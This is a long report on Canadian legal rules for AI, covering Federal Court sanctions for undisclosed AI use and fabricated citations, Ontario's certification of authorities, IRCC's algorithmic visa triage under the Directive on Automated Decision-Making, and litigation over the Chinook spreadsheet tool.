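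Each side in an immigration case pays its own legal costs, whoever wins, unless the court finds special reasons to order otherwise. Moore found that the concealment and the failure to verify together amounted to special reasons. In this first ruling, dated April 28, 2025 (2025 FC 1060), she gave the lawyer ten days to argue that he should not pay the costs himself.

The lawyer apologized and took full responsibility. He said that he had relied on the tool in good faith, that his clients had been slow to give him instructions, and that he had not charged them for the work. The Federal Court (2025) ordered him to pay the minister $100 personally in its second ruling, 2025 FC 1138, on June 24.

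Moore first found that his conduct had caused unnecessary costs. She then had to decide, with what the case law calls extreme caution, whether he should pay them. She accepted that much of his explanation counted in his favour. But she said "the real issue" was his failure to declare the use of AI, rather than the use itself, and noted that even his apology did not mention the court's notice. She wrote that a declaration alerts the other side and the court so that they can do the necessary checks.

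It is odd to treat a missing declaration as more serious than false law, because a lawyer who makes up a case without AI misleads the court just as badly and has nothing to declare. Moore's reasoning makes more sense for this particular file, where a declaration would have told the court immediately why it could not find the cases. She also counted the lawyer's reliance on the false authorities against him, and agreed with an Ontario judge that lawyers who submit fake cases breach their duties to the court whether or not AI was involved.

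She distinguished *Zhang v Chen*, a 2024 British Columbia ruling, on the ground that the lawyer in that case never relied on the invented authorities. Moore said the judge there declined to award costs, although Diner had said in his video that the lawyer in that case had to pay costs personally.

### The minister's silence

The minister's lawyers did not respond to the four directions or to the April order, and made no submissions on costs. Moore called this inappropriate. She wrote that they should have told the court about the false cases, assuming they had noticed them when they received the argument.

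Their silence lowered the amount Hussein's lawyer had to pay. Moore used as a reference point a 2024 immigration case in which another judge had ordered a lawyer to pay $350 personally. She settled on $100 partly because Hussein's lawyer had worked unpaid, and partly because the minister's inaction had made matters worse and the minister should not benefit from it. Losing at most a few hundred dollars is a very mild penalty for a government department. The notice does not oblige a party to report the other side's false citations, and Moore did not name a rule that does.

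The episode weakens one of the court's main arguments for declarations. Diner said in his video that the court hopes opposing counsel will do most of the checking. In *Hussein* the opposing lawyers had the argument, but it was the court that searched for the cases. Perhaps the lawyers would have looked harder if the first paragraph had mentioned AI. If they had noticed the problem and kept quiet, a declaration would have added little.

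Sergio Karas, an immigration lawyer, expects *Hussein* to become the leading Canadian statement on lawyers' use of AI. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) compares the case with rulings in which judges accepted the government's use of software as long as an officer remained responsible for the decision.

### Later sanctions

Two weeks after the $100 order, the court dealt with Munchang Choi, who had no lawyer and showed no regret. Choi was in a long dispute with Lloyd's Register Canada, and his motion record, the papers supporting a request to the court, cited "Fontaine v Canada, 2004 FC 1777". An associate judge ordered him to produce that ruling and, if he had used AI, to address the court's notice. Choi admitted using AI for drafting and preliminary research but denied that it had invented the case. He said he had meant a different *Fontaine*, from Ontario's Court of Appeal, and had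 written the citation incorrectly.

The Federal Court (2025) did not believe him. He had cited *Fontaine* on the court's power to summon witnesses, but the real case was about residential schools. In 2024 the Canada Industrial Relations Board had already found that only two of the more than 30 legal references in his submissions were accurate, and both came from the other side's papers. The board had told him about the Federal Court's notice, yet he still had not filed a declaration.

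Justice Simon Fothergill removed the motion record from the court file, which he described as "a very modest sanction", and ordered Choi to pay $500. He thought costs at a higher rate might have been justified, but Lloyd's had not asked for them. Choi, who has no legal training, had to pay five times as much as the lawyer in *Hussein*, mainly because he had been warned before and insisted that he had done nothing wrong. In Law360 Canada's *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*, Leitch, a commentator from a project that supports self-represented litigants, distinguishes people who rely on false AI output by accident from those who do so repeatedly and recklessly after learning of the problem.

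Another self-represented litigant did the same in *Arora v CN*. According to Canadian Lawyer's summary, Associate Judge Kathleen Ring found that two cited rulings did not exist and concluded that generative AI was the only logical explanation.

*Messa*, 2025 FC 1557, which the IRB cites in its warning against padded submissions, came later in 2025. It may be the case described in *Lawyer ordered to pay costs for non-disclosure of gen AI use* (Schmitz, 2025). That article reported on October 7 that an associate judge had recently ordered an immigration lawyer to pay costs personally for submitting two defective AI-generated precedents and not disclosing the use of AI. Those facts closely resemble *Hussein*, but the *Hussein* order was more than three months old by then.

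The court went further in March 2026. It dismissed a national Indigenous fisheries organization's request for more time to seek judicial review, and ordered both the organization and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs because they had relied on case law invented by AI (Singh, 2026, *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*). Solicitor-client costs come close to the winner's actual legal bill, while an ordinary award covers only part of it. Canadian Lawyer's *National Indigenous Fisheries Institute v. AGC et al* appears to describe the same case. The institute wanted to stop the termination of an agreement on managing aquatic resources, so it had much more at stake than the costs.

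Other Canadian bodies have ordered much larger sums than the Federal Court's $100 and $500. In *Reddy v Saroya* (2026), the Alberta Court of Appeal made a lawyer personally pay $17,550, according to Practice Source's *Canada*. In June 2026 a lawyer who had used citations invented by AI had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, the profession's regulator. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said this was the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

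### How many filings carry a declaration

Almost no filings include an AI declaration. By early November 2024 the court had received two, one in English and one in French. For all of 2024, Crampton put the number at "three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings, or at most about one in 7,000.

Crampton saw three possible explanations: lawyers were not using AI to draft, did not know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it. The first is hard to believe. He told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands. Some of them will have used it only for tasks that need no declaration, but generative AI had been widely available for two years, and three or four declarations cannot be anywhere near the number of documents it helped to write.

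In the same interview, a few days before his retirement in October 2025, Crampton called the low numbers "disconcerting". He described the $100 order as a signal and warned that the court would not hesitate to increase the amounts or begin contempt proceedings against lawyers who ignored its directions.

So far, though, the court has mostly caught the lawyers and litigants it punished through their false citations. A lawyer who drafts with AI, checks everything carefully and declares nothing is very unlikely to be caught. The court therefore enforces the rule mainly against people who also failed to check their work, and the few declarations it receives are a poor guide to how widely parties use AI.

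### Is a declaration useful after a person has checked the text?

On the day the first notice came out, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) argued in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI* that it was unnecessary. He agreed that courts should worry about invented cases and that lawyers must check their sources, but he saw no convincing reason to disclose AI's help once a person had properly verified the text. He argued that a declaration could then mislead readers and discourage lawyers from using tools that make legal services cheaper.

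He also objected to the rule's breadth. It seemed to cover any part of a document, however small, and to apply to affidavits and expert reports as well as legal argument. Lawyers would have to ask every witness and expert about their software, and would breach the rule if one of them concealed something.

The 2024 revision met some of these objections by exempting expert reports and AI suggestions that a writer applies by hand, but the court made no change in response to the main one. Diner replied that lawyers are responsible for checking the text but must still declare the AI use because AI created the content. The declaration lets the other side and the judge's law clerks make their own checks. It also sets a single standard for people without lawyers and for lawyers from provinces with different professional rules.

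The court's argument is stronger on trust, because a judge cannot tell from a filing which lawyers have verified their work. Hussein's lawyer sincerely believed his tool was reliable. But a declaration helps only if it leads someone to check, and the people who most need checking are the least likely to make one. Sookman's worry that requiring a declaration will discourage the use of helpful tools has little support so far, since lawyers seem to be using the tools without declaring it.

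Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who builds citation-checking software, searched for published Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases in a party's submissions (*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, 2026). He found 7 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. The court or tribunal found or presumed that AI was the source in 82 of these 111 decisions. The search misses false cases that nobody noticed, so the true number is higher.

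In 87 of the 111 decisions, the party had no lawyer. Macintosh Zheng points out that someone who does not know that chatbots invent cases may comply with a disclosure rule and still cite invented cases. The declaration warns the judge but does not make the citations more accurate. Macintosh Zheng makes the same criticism of Ontario's alternative.

### Ontario's certificate

In Ontario's Superior Court, parties must certify their authorities but do not have to say whether they used AI. Under a recent addition to the province's civil rules, the lawyer, or someone the lawyer has authorized, must sign a statement in the factum (the written legal argument) certifying that they are satisfied that every authority in it is authentic. The rule, which the court reproduces in its practice direction, presumes that a case is authentic if it appears on CanLII, on a court or government website, or with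 a commercial publisher of rulings.

The court issued new directions on AI for civil and family cases on November 13, 2025, according to Gardiner Roberts' *Using Generative AI in court a penny wise a pound foolish*. In civil cases, lawyers and litigants must verify any legal information they get from AI against authoritative sources. They must also link each case to a free public website where possible and point to the relevant paragraph. The court warns that it "will not tolerate inadvertence". Hull & Hull's *Artificial Intelligence and the Consolidated Civil Practice Directions* (2026) lists costs, adjournment, dismissal of the case, contempt proceedings and referral to the Law Society as possible consequences.

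The lawyer in *Hussein* had not checked his cases, so he could not honestly have signed the certificate, and a CanLII search would have exposed the two invented cases within minutes. The certificate would have helped less with the real case cited for an invented test, because that authority was authentic. The duty to link to a specific paragraph would help there, since a reader could quickly see that the paragraph was about something else.

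In *Ko v Li*, a 2025 Ontario case, a lawyer who had cited fake cases apologized and avoided a finding of contempt, though she had to take further training and could not bill her client for the motion. Moore found the case somewhat distinguishable because Hussein's lawyer had broken the Federal Court's rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use, and Ontario has no such rule.

Ontario's rule aims more directly at the harm, and it applies equally when a lawyer misremembers a case without using any software. The Federal Court's rule covers more of the document, including facts, translations and arguments that cite no authority. The IRB combined the two approaches in 2026 by requiring a declaration that also names the person who verified the authorities. But neither rule helps much with Macintosh Zheng's typical case, an unrepresented person who signs in good faith.

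Canadian courts take different approaches to AI disclosure. In a *Canadian Lawyer* survey, Mach (2026) counted 21 Canadian courts with some guidance on generative AI for lawyers and litigants. Since June 2023, Manitoba's Court of King's Bench has required parties to indicate how they used AI, while the Provincial Court of British Columbia expects them to disclose it when a judge asks.

### The court's promise about its own use of AI

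The court published a policy on its own use of AI alongside the first notice in 2023 and updated it on September 29, 2025. Under the Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it will not use AI, and more specifically automated decision-making tools, in its judgments and orders, including to decide the issues the parties raise, without first consulting the public. The court could still start using these tools after a consultation.

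The policy covers judges and their law clerks and makes them aware that they need to verify AI output. It commits the court to outside audits of any AI-assisted data processing it adopts, and to consulting the people concerned before any use of AI that could affect the profession or the public.

The specialists who translate the court's rulings already use AI. The court says that the tools do not replace the human translators and that a quality control system checks the results. It has chosen to disclose this practice once, on its website, and its policy does not provide for a label on each translated ruling. A party who files an AI translation, however, must declare it in that document.

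Crampton told Schmitz that the court had also tested AI on bench memos, the summaries that law clerks write to prepare judges for a case. Clerks and AI wrote memos on the same topics, and several judges tried to tell which was which. The judges preferred the AI's version nearly a quarter of the time. The clerks were not yet using AI to write real memos, but Crampton said their workload had reached its limit as immigration cases multiplied. If they start doing so, a judge could read an AI summary of a refugee's file before deciding the case. The policy does not make clear whether that would count as using AI "in making" a judgment.

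Crampton drew the line at AI that drafts decisions. He had no concern about spellcheckers, but thought a judge who used AI to cut a 30-page draft to 15 pages might be affecting the substance. He expected pressure to grow and called the present restraint "a dam that is eventually going to burst". Diner, who explained the declaration to litigants in 2024, has since become Chief Justice.

Mistakes in the court's own rulings can now also raise suspicions of AI use. Macintosh Zheng's company checked nearly 2,500 decisions published between January 2025 and August 2026 and found 38 in which a case name had the wrong citation code. He told Mach that one reason for reporting these errors to the court was that he feared readers would wrongly blame AI for them.

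## Canada's visitor visa triage system and its algorithmic impact assessment

A visitor visa application can pass through IRCC's sorting software without anyone adding an AI declaration to the file. The department must describe the software to the public before using it, under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. IRCC has published an assessment under the Directive for the system that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad.

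According to Mabkhout's *Directive* (2026), the idea began with a 2017 paper by Michael Karlin, an employee of the Treasury Board Secretariat. Karlin then drafted the rules publicly with experts from several countries. The rules took effect on April 1, 2019, and departments had to comply from April 1, 2020. The Treasury Board most recently amended them in 2025.

### Which systems the Directive covers

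The Directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions must comply, whether or not their software counts as AI. The Directive covers neural networks as well as sets of rules that officers wrote from experience. It does not cover a program that applies an age limit fixed by regulation, because applying the limit takes no judgment.

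Software also counts when an officer makes the final decision, if it gives the officer a score or summary or settles one step of the decision. One of the guide's examples is sorting applications by complexity using "machine-defined criteria", which is very close to what IRCC does with visitor visas. Another is presenting an officer with information from several sources, which is relevant to the dispute over Chinook, IRCC's spreadsheet tool.

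The Directive does not cover research and testing, although it does cover pilots that affect real applicants. Some institutions, including the tax agency, are exempt by statute. The Directive also excludes national security systems, which could matter in immigration, where officials screen people for security as well as eligibility. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a government-wide review board for an exception.

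Systems that a department built or bought before April 2020 are exempt until the department changes them significantly. Routine maintenance and minor retraining do not end the exemption, but a change in the client population does.

### What each impact level requires

For every system, the department must publish an algorithmic impact assessment before launch, test the data and the model for unintended bias, monitor the results, consult its lawyers, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Other duties depend on the assessment's impact level, from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). The table lists the main ones from the 2023 wording of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

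| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | Same, plus published documentation of the system | Same as level III |
| Explanation | General description online | Individual explanation with any refusal | Same as level II | Same as level II |
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
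| Study of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A person must make the final decision | Same as level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

IRCC's visitor visa system is at impact level II. From level II up, an expert must review a system and a refused applicant must get an individual explanation. Level II is also the highest level at which software may decide without a person.

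The 2025 amendments kept this structure and tightened several duties that apply to every system. According to Mabkhout, departments must now approve an assessment's results before publishing them. Public notices must cover systems that assist decisions as well as those that make them. Bias testing must look for human rights violations, and departments must confirm that the data used to train a system is relevant, accurate and up to date. The Directive no longer defines AI, so readers have to consult a separate policy, which uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

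The Secretariat proposed in its consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), that a person refused at level II or above should learn the main factors behind the system's output, such as the weights in a score, and how officers used that output. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use those records to correct problems. Recourse would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access", a standard that an application for leave at the Federal Court hardly meets.

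The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a change that would have reduced openness. The directive's 2023 text required departments to release source code that the government owned, with exceptions for classified and otherwise protected material. The review recommended dropping this requirement because the government had already withdrawn the rules that made departments publish other code. That reason supports consistency across government, but it does not address the concern of an applicant who wants to know how a particular model treated people like them.

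### Whether an applicant can enforce the Directive

Applicants mostly cannot enforce Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Mabkhout classes it as soft law, which binds departments but gives people outside government no rights and no way to complain about a breach. The person most likely to face consequences is the assistant deputy minister responsible for the system, and only if someone in government decides to act. The Treasury Board has strong leverage, since departments need its approval for funding. Departments must tell people about recourse, but only about remedies that already exist, which for a refused visitor means the Federal Court.

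Mabkhout takes the published numbers as a sign of weak compliance. The federal AI register lists more than 400 systems that departments are studying, building or using, but the government's online portal held only 32 impact assessments in 2026. Many of the 400 would not need an assessment because they play no part in decisions about people, so the comparison suggests a problem but does not show how large it is.

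An applicant might still use the Directive to support an argument about procedural fairness. Its public promise of notice and an explanation is relevant to two of the *Baker* factors, the expectations that officials have created and the procedures that the agency itself has chosen. But a legitimate expectation can entitle an applicant only to a procedure, such as an explanation, and not to a visa, and courts already hold that visa applicants are owed a low level of procedural fairness. The applicant also needs some reason to think that software handled the file.

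### How the questionnaire produces a level

Departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions that measure risk and 41 that measure what the department has done to reduce it. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, effects on people and the environment up to 52, the project up to 22, the system up to 17, the algorithm up to 15 and the type of decision up to 8.

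The answers about safeguards add up to a mitigation score of at most 77. The Secretariat combines the two scores as follows, where *R* is the raw score and *M* the mitigation score:

- If *M* is below 80% of its maximum (61 points or fewer), the current score is *R*.
- If *M* is 80% or more (62 points or more), the current score is 0.85 × *R*.

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I is 0% to 25%, level II is 26% to 50%, level III is 51% to 75%, and level IV is 76% to 100%. On the current scale, level II covers roughly 44 to 84 points.

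Safeguards lower a system's score only once they earn a set number of points. A system with a raw score of 99, or 59% of the maximum, is at level III, where a person must make the final decision. It stays there with 61 points for safeguards, but one more point lowers its current score to about 84, just under 50%. That puts it at level II, where the Directive doesn't require a person to decide. A department with a raw score slightly above the cutoff for level III therefore has a strong incentive to earn the last few safeguard points, while one that scores 20 for safeguards would get no reduction by raising that to 50.

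Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. For questions about risk, however, an unknown answer counts as low risk. A team that has never studied whether its decisions are reversible could therefore score better than one that found they are not.

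Departments should complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, and publish the second version. They must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. New safeguards do not lower a system's impact level unless the department completes a new assessment.

### One application through the system

Suppose a retired teacher in Nairobi applies online to visit her daughter in Toronto. The department must decide whether she is eligible and whether she is admissible. Eligibility mostly depends on whether she is a genuine visitor who will leave when her stay ends. Haghshenas, the entrepreneur in the earlier work permit case, lost on a question of this kind. Admissibility covers matters such as criminal records, security and health.

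The software deals with the first question. It applies rules written by experienced officers and a statistical model, which may rely on combinations of features that no officer wrote down as a rule. Together, the rules and the model sort the application as low, medium or high complexity.

If the teacher's file is low in complexity, the system approves her eligibility automatically. An officer then checks whether she is admissible and makes the final decision. If the file's complexity is medium or high, an officer also assesses her eligibility, reviewing her bank statements, ties to Kenya and reasons for travelling, and may conclude that she would not go home.

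The Directive does not require an officer at the end of this process, because the system is at level II, but IRCC has chosen to keep one. IRCC could later remove officers from routine approvals without breaking the rule on human involvement, although it would first have to update its assessment.

### From pilots for China and India to every overseas application

IRCC began sorting visitor visa applications this way in 2018, in two pilots, one for online applications from China and one for those from India. By January 2022 it had extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. According to its catalogue entry, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) was published on January 21, 2022, and the system is meant to streamline the eligibility assessment for "all overseas temporary resident visa applications."

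Tools that IRCC developed before April 2020 were exempt from the Directive as long as they stayed unchanged. Under the government's current guidance, extending a system to a new population of clients ends the exemption. On that reading, the expansion from two countries to the whole world brought the triage system under the Directive. The timing fits, since IRCC published its assessment in the month of the expansion. It had not published one during the original pilots, so those applicants could not consult it.

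The department has since published assessments for other immigration systems. The Open Government Portal lists one from October 2022 for people extending a visit from inside Canada, one from January 2023 for Ukrainians applying under an emergency travel program, and one from May 2024 for spouses and partners who apply from abroad. These spouses and partners have better remedies than visitors because their sponsors can usually appeal to the IRB.

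### The 2018 peer review

The visitor visa assessment comes with a peer review that the National Research Council, a federal research body, wrote in 2018. A federal body is an acceptable reviewer at level II, but the review predates the Directive and, as IRCC notes, "does not cover all considerations" under it.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a reviewer should now start by checking the department's answers to the questionnaire and confirming the impact level. If any answers need correcting, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with them. The reviewer then looks at whether the training data represents the people the system will sort, whether the results could be unfair, and whether the department is ready to give the notices and explanations the Directive requires. The reviewer's report should identify the version of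 the model, and the department should publish the report before launch.

The National Research Council reviewed the system in 2018, at the pilot stage. It could not have checked IRCC's assessment, which was published more than three years later. A model that works fairly for applicants from China and India may not do so for applicants from other countries, where people hold different documents, travel less or have different histories with Canadian visa officers. The review therefore cannot settle whether the worldwide system treats nationalities fairly. The Council may have given good advice on the method, and IRCC may have tested the expanded system internally, but the peer review is the only outside check published with the assessment.

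### Scoring a simpler IRCC tool

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the department scored two related tools for work permit applications made inside Canada, including those by recent graduates. Like the visitor visa system, these tools sort applications by complexity and approve the eligibility of routine ones, but they use only rules written by IRCC staff, with no machine learning. They were also rated level II.

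The published answers add up to the raw score of 52. IRCC gave itself 9 points for the project and its risk profile, none for the algorithm, 1 for the type of decision, 20 for impact and 22 for data. It scored 35 for safeguards. The current score is also 52, so IRCC got no deduction. It used an earlier version of the questionnaire, whose maximum scores may have been different. On today's scale, 52 points is 31% of the maximum raw score and 35 is 45% of the maximum for safeguards, which also gives level II with no deduction.

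Changing a few individual answers would be unlikely to change the result. On today's scale, the tools would need about 34 more points to reach level III. Even if IRCC had given the algorithm the full 15 points instead of zero, the total would have been 67, or 40%. The questionnaire gives the algorithm so little weight that a statistical model and a list of fixed rules can easily end up at the same level, as the visitor visa system and the work permit tools did.

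Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. IRCC agreed that the stakes of work permit decisions are very high, which added 4 points, but it rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which added 1. It gave the same lowest rating to the effects on rights, on dignity and privacy, and on health. All four ratings depend on IRCC's reasoning that the tools can only sort files and approve eligibility, so they cannot hurt anyone.

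In the questionnaire, IRCC answered no to whether the algorithm would be "a (trade) secret", which scored zero points. In the same document, it stated that it may not disclose the rules to the public, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. The two answers are compatible if "trade secret" means a company's commercial secret, but the rules are secret from the applicant either way.

### Data, bias and appeal

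The work permit tools use far more than the application form. According to IRCC, the data includes medical information from the doctors who examine applicants, enforcement records from the border agency, and information from police and other investigators. Foreign governments, mainly the United States, Australia and New Zealand, also supply information, and applicants may not know what those governments have sent.

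To guard against bias, IRCC relies on experienced officers, lawyers, data scientists and senior executives to review the rules before launch and at intervals afterwards. It also checks the results for effects on different groups. A lawyer can read a rule written by a person and ask why it is there, but it is harder to review patterns that a model has learned from thousands of old decisions, as the visitor visa model has. Such a pattern can look neutral and still favour some nationalities. For example, favouring applicants who have travelled to Canada before can disadvantage people from countries with high refusal rates, who have had fewer chances to travel.

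The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has noticed this problem. In 2024 it proposed adding questions to the questionnaire, including whether a system's variables could be "proxies for protected characteristics", meaning neutral-looking features that stand in for something like race or national origin.

IRCC also runs a quality check on whether officers make the same positive eligibility decisions as the work permit tools, and claims that this ensures the tools have introduced no bias. The check catches cases where the software approves someone an officer would have questioned. But bias could also lie in cases where the software fails to approve someone an officer would have found routine, and a check on positive decisions alone would miss those.

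IRCC rates the tool's effects as reversible, noting that refused work permit applicants have 90 days to apply again and can seek judicial review. However, the same tool would sort the second application.

### Whether triage is part of the decision

IRCC's main defence of its triage systems is that they never refuse anyone or recommend refusal. Every refusal comes from an officer who has assessed the file, which is an important safeguard. IRCC can also argue that the systems leave nobody worse off. Officers assessed every applicant's eligibility before the software arrived, and they still assess applicants it sorts as complex, possibly sooner because they no longer spend time on the easy files.

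Despite this defence, sorting can still change the outcome. Suppose officers would refuse 20 out of every 100 people with files like the teacher's because they doubt that those people would leave Canada. None of the 100 would be refused on that ground if the software approved their eligibility, but 20 would be if it sent all the files to officers. The software would have refused nobody, and every officer may have acted in good faith without knowing how the files were sorted, but the sorting would still have determined whether those 20 people could be refused on that ground.

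IRCC could reply that the 20 would have lost under the old system as well. That is right, and it is a good answer to the charge that the software creates refusals, but it does not answer a complaint about unequal treatment. If two people have equally strong cases and only one gets automatic approval, the other has lost a real advantage, even compared with a system in which nobody had it. The complaint becomes serious if the people who miss out come mostly from certain countries.

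A second worry is that the system's sorting affects how an officer reads the file. Mabkhout draws on earlier scholarship about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output because it seems neutral and scientific. She criticizes the Directive for doing little about this bias beyond requiring a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. That requirement would not solve the problem, since the bias affects the human who decides.

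IRCC relies on training to keep the triage results of its work permit tools from influencing officers. Officers receive a spreadsheet that shows the result for each application alongside key information from the application. The user manual describes the triage groups as administrative, with no bearing on a client's risk. Hiding the result would be safer but might not be enough, because an officer who receives only the files that the software did not clear will soon notice that many of them are weak, and may start to expect weak files.

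None of this proves that triage raises the refusal rate for people sorted as complex. They are presumably refused more often than routine applicants, but any accurate sort would produce that difference by putting weaker applications in the complex group. IRCC could test for an effect by giving officers a random sample of routine and complex files, with the same mix for each officer and the sorting hidden. If officers refused complex files less often in the sample than in normal work, the sorting would be influencing them. The test would also show how many people sorted as complex an officer would have approved without difficulty.

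In determining whether the Directive applies, the Government of Canada treats a system as part of the decision if it makes one of a series of decisions that lead to the final one, and lists sorting by machine-defined complexity as an example. That is hard to reconcile with the IRB's statement to Parliament that triage is an administrative transaction and not a decision. For routine files, IRCC's visitor visa system not only sorts applications but also decides eligibility, one of the two questions on which the visa depends.

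The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also seems to doubt that only refusals cause harm. In 2024 it proposed asking whether "not being subject to the use of the tool" would negatively affect anyone. It also wanted departments to rate the impact on people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks. Both questions apply directly to an applicant who should have received automatic approval and did not. Answering them properly would take more evidence than the fact that the tool cannot refuse applications.

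A court would look at the case differently, because under *Vavilov* a judge starts with the officer's reasons. If the officer soundly explained why the teacher might not leave Canada, the court would probably uphold the decision, even if fairer sorting would have spared her the officer's assessment. To win, she would need evidence that the sorting itself was unfair or that it distorted the officer's reasons.

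### What an applicant is told

Before applying, the teacher can learn in general terms from public documents that IRCC uses such a system, though none of them concerns her own file. At level II the department must post a plain-language notice wherever it offers the service. The department also explains its use of automation and analytics on a Digital Transparency page, and anyone can download the assessment and the 2018 peer review from the government's portal.

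The Directive entitles applicants to an individual explanation only if the department refuses them. An applicant who gets her visa after a long wait would never learn whether the software had put her in the slow queue, or why.

If IRCC refuses an applicant, it should tell her considerably more, at least on paper. The level II requirements printed in IRCC's work permit assessment apply to "any decision that results in the denial of a benefit or service", and do not say that the software must have made the decision. IRCC must explain the system's role, the data and criteria it used, the output it produced and the main factors behind the decision. If the software sorted the applicant's file, the output is the complexity group, so on a plain reading IRCC should tell her which group she was in.

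For its work permit tools, however, IRCC will not release the rules or the spreadsheets that show officers the triage results. IRCC has a legitimate concern, because people who knew the rules could shape their applications to fit them, and some would lie to do so. That concern is much weaker for the result in a single case. Telling the teacher that her file was sorted as medium in complexity would help a fraudster very little, and it would let her lawyer ask for the right document.

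## Court challenges to Chinook, the visa officers' spreadsheet tool

Since the early 2020s, applicants have asked the Federal Court to review how IRCC's software handled their files. Most of these cases concern Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that officers use for visitor, study permit and work permit applications. Some applicants won, but each time because the officer's reasons were poor. No judge is known to have ordered IRCC to disclose how an officer used the tool in a particular case.

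### What officers see in Chinook

IRCC piloted Chinook in 2018 and launched it in 2019, according to IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. In IRCC's case database, an officer has to open several screens to read one application, and the screens load slowly in countries with poor internet connections. Chinook puts the same data in one place, an Excel spreadsheet. Officers may choose not to use it. In March 2022 the government told Parliament that it did not use Chinook for permanent residence applications, according to openparliament.ca.

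Chinook has separate modules for different stages of the work. Justice Michael Battista described the two most important in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the most detailed ruling on Chinook so far. Officers review applications in Module 3, which sorts the information into columns such as age and marital status, and they can open the applicant's documents at the same time. They make decisions in Module 4, which offers pre-written reasons for refusal that they can adapt to the applicant.

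An officer handling the file of the retired teacher from Nairobi could therefore see her age and marital status in neighbouring columns, open her bank statements if they seemed relevant, and pick a ready-made sentence about weak ties to Kenya. The officer might also type a reminder into the spreadsheet as a "working note", which a Chinook user manual compares to a post-it note.

Another module handles risk indicators, which warn officers about a trend that IRCC has detected or some other cause for concern. Keywords can also help an applicant, for example by marking someone who needs a quick answer because of a wedding or a conference. According to IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a later committee briefing, experienced officers, not Chinook, write the indicators and keywords. If an application has none, the database shows "N/A".

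In December 2020, IRCC measured Chinook's effect in a sample of its overseas offices and found efficiency gains of 18% to 30%. It attributes the gains to less waiting for slow systems and shorter reviews, which it maintains are no less thorough. Applicants' lawyers doubt that officers can review applications faster and just as thoroughly.

### Why IRCC says Chinook is not AI

IRCC argues that Chinook only displays information and has no advanced analytics for making decisions or built-in decision-making algorithm. The department's statistical sorting systems run separately from Chinook. IRCC is right about the functions described so far, since copying database fields into columns and offering a menu of sentences takes no machine learning.

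Whether Chinook counts as AI matters less than IRCC's briefings imply. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making can apply to software that is not AI, and IRCC planned an algorithmic impact assessment for Chinook. A plain spreadsheet can also affect a decision, because using a ready-made reason for refusal takes less effort than writing one.

The lawyer Will Tao described a second tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, in his evidence in *Mehrara*. It scans every incoming temporary resident application for combinations of data that match a high-risk pattern. Algorithms build the patterns by mining old applications with known bad outcomes, such as study permits where IRCC later found that the holder had misrepresented something. Other risk indicators include criminality, fraud and the likelihood that a person will claim refugee status.

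When the data-mining tool finds a match, it first sends a summary to an officer in a Risk Assessment Unit, who decides whether to investigate. The officer deciding the application then receives the results. IRCC can also adopt a pattern the tool has found as an approved risk indicator in Chinook. This is consistent with IRCC's statement that officers submit the indicators, but the officer would be approving a pattern found by data mining. Chinook would then show officers something that algorithms had helped to produce, even if it contained no AI itself.

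### *Ocran*: the government asks for a ruling

Many lawyers first learned about Chinook from the government's evidence in court. Andie Daponte, an IRCC director responsible for modernizing its overseas network, swore affidavits about the tool in two Federal Court cases in 2021, one brought by Shafquat Zahra and the other by Abigail Ocran. Someone later filed an access-to-information request for all the department's records about these affidavits, and IRCC released 103 pages in response, *A-2021-70080* (2022).

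Tao had already noticed refusal letters that were full of template language and read as if nobody had looked at the documents. "Chinook really connected the dots," he said in The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*.

Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, had been admitted to a two-year business diploma program at a Calgary college. Her uncle, a Calgary taxi driver, had paid the deposit and promised to cover the rest. In December 2020, an officer at the Canadian consulate in Shanghai refused her a study permit, doubting that there was enough money, that her study plan made sense and that she would go home afterwards.

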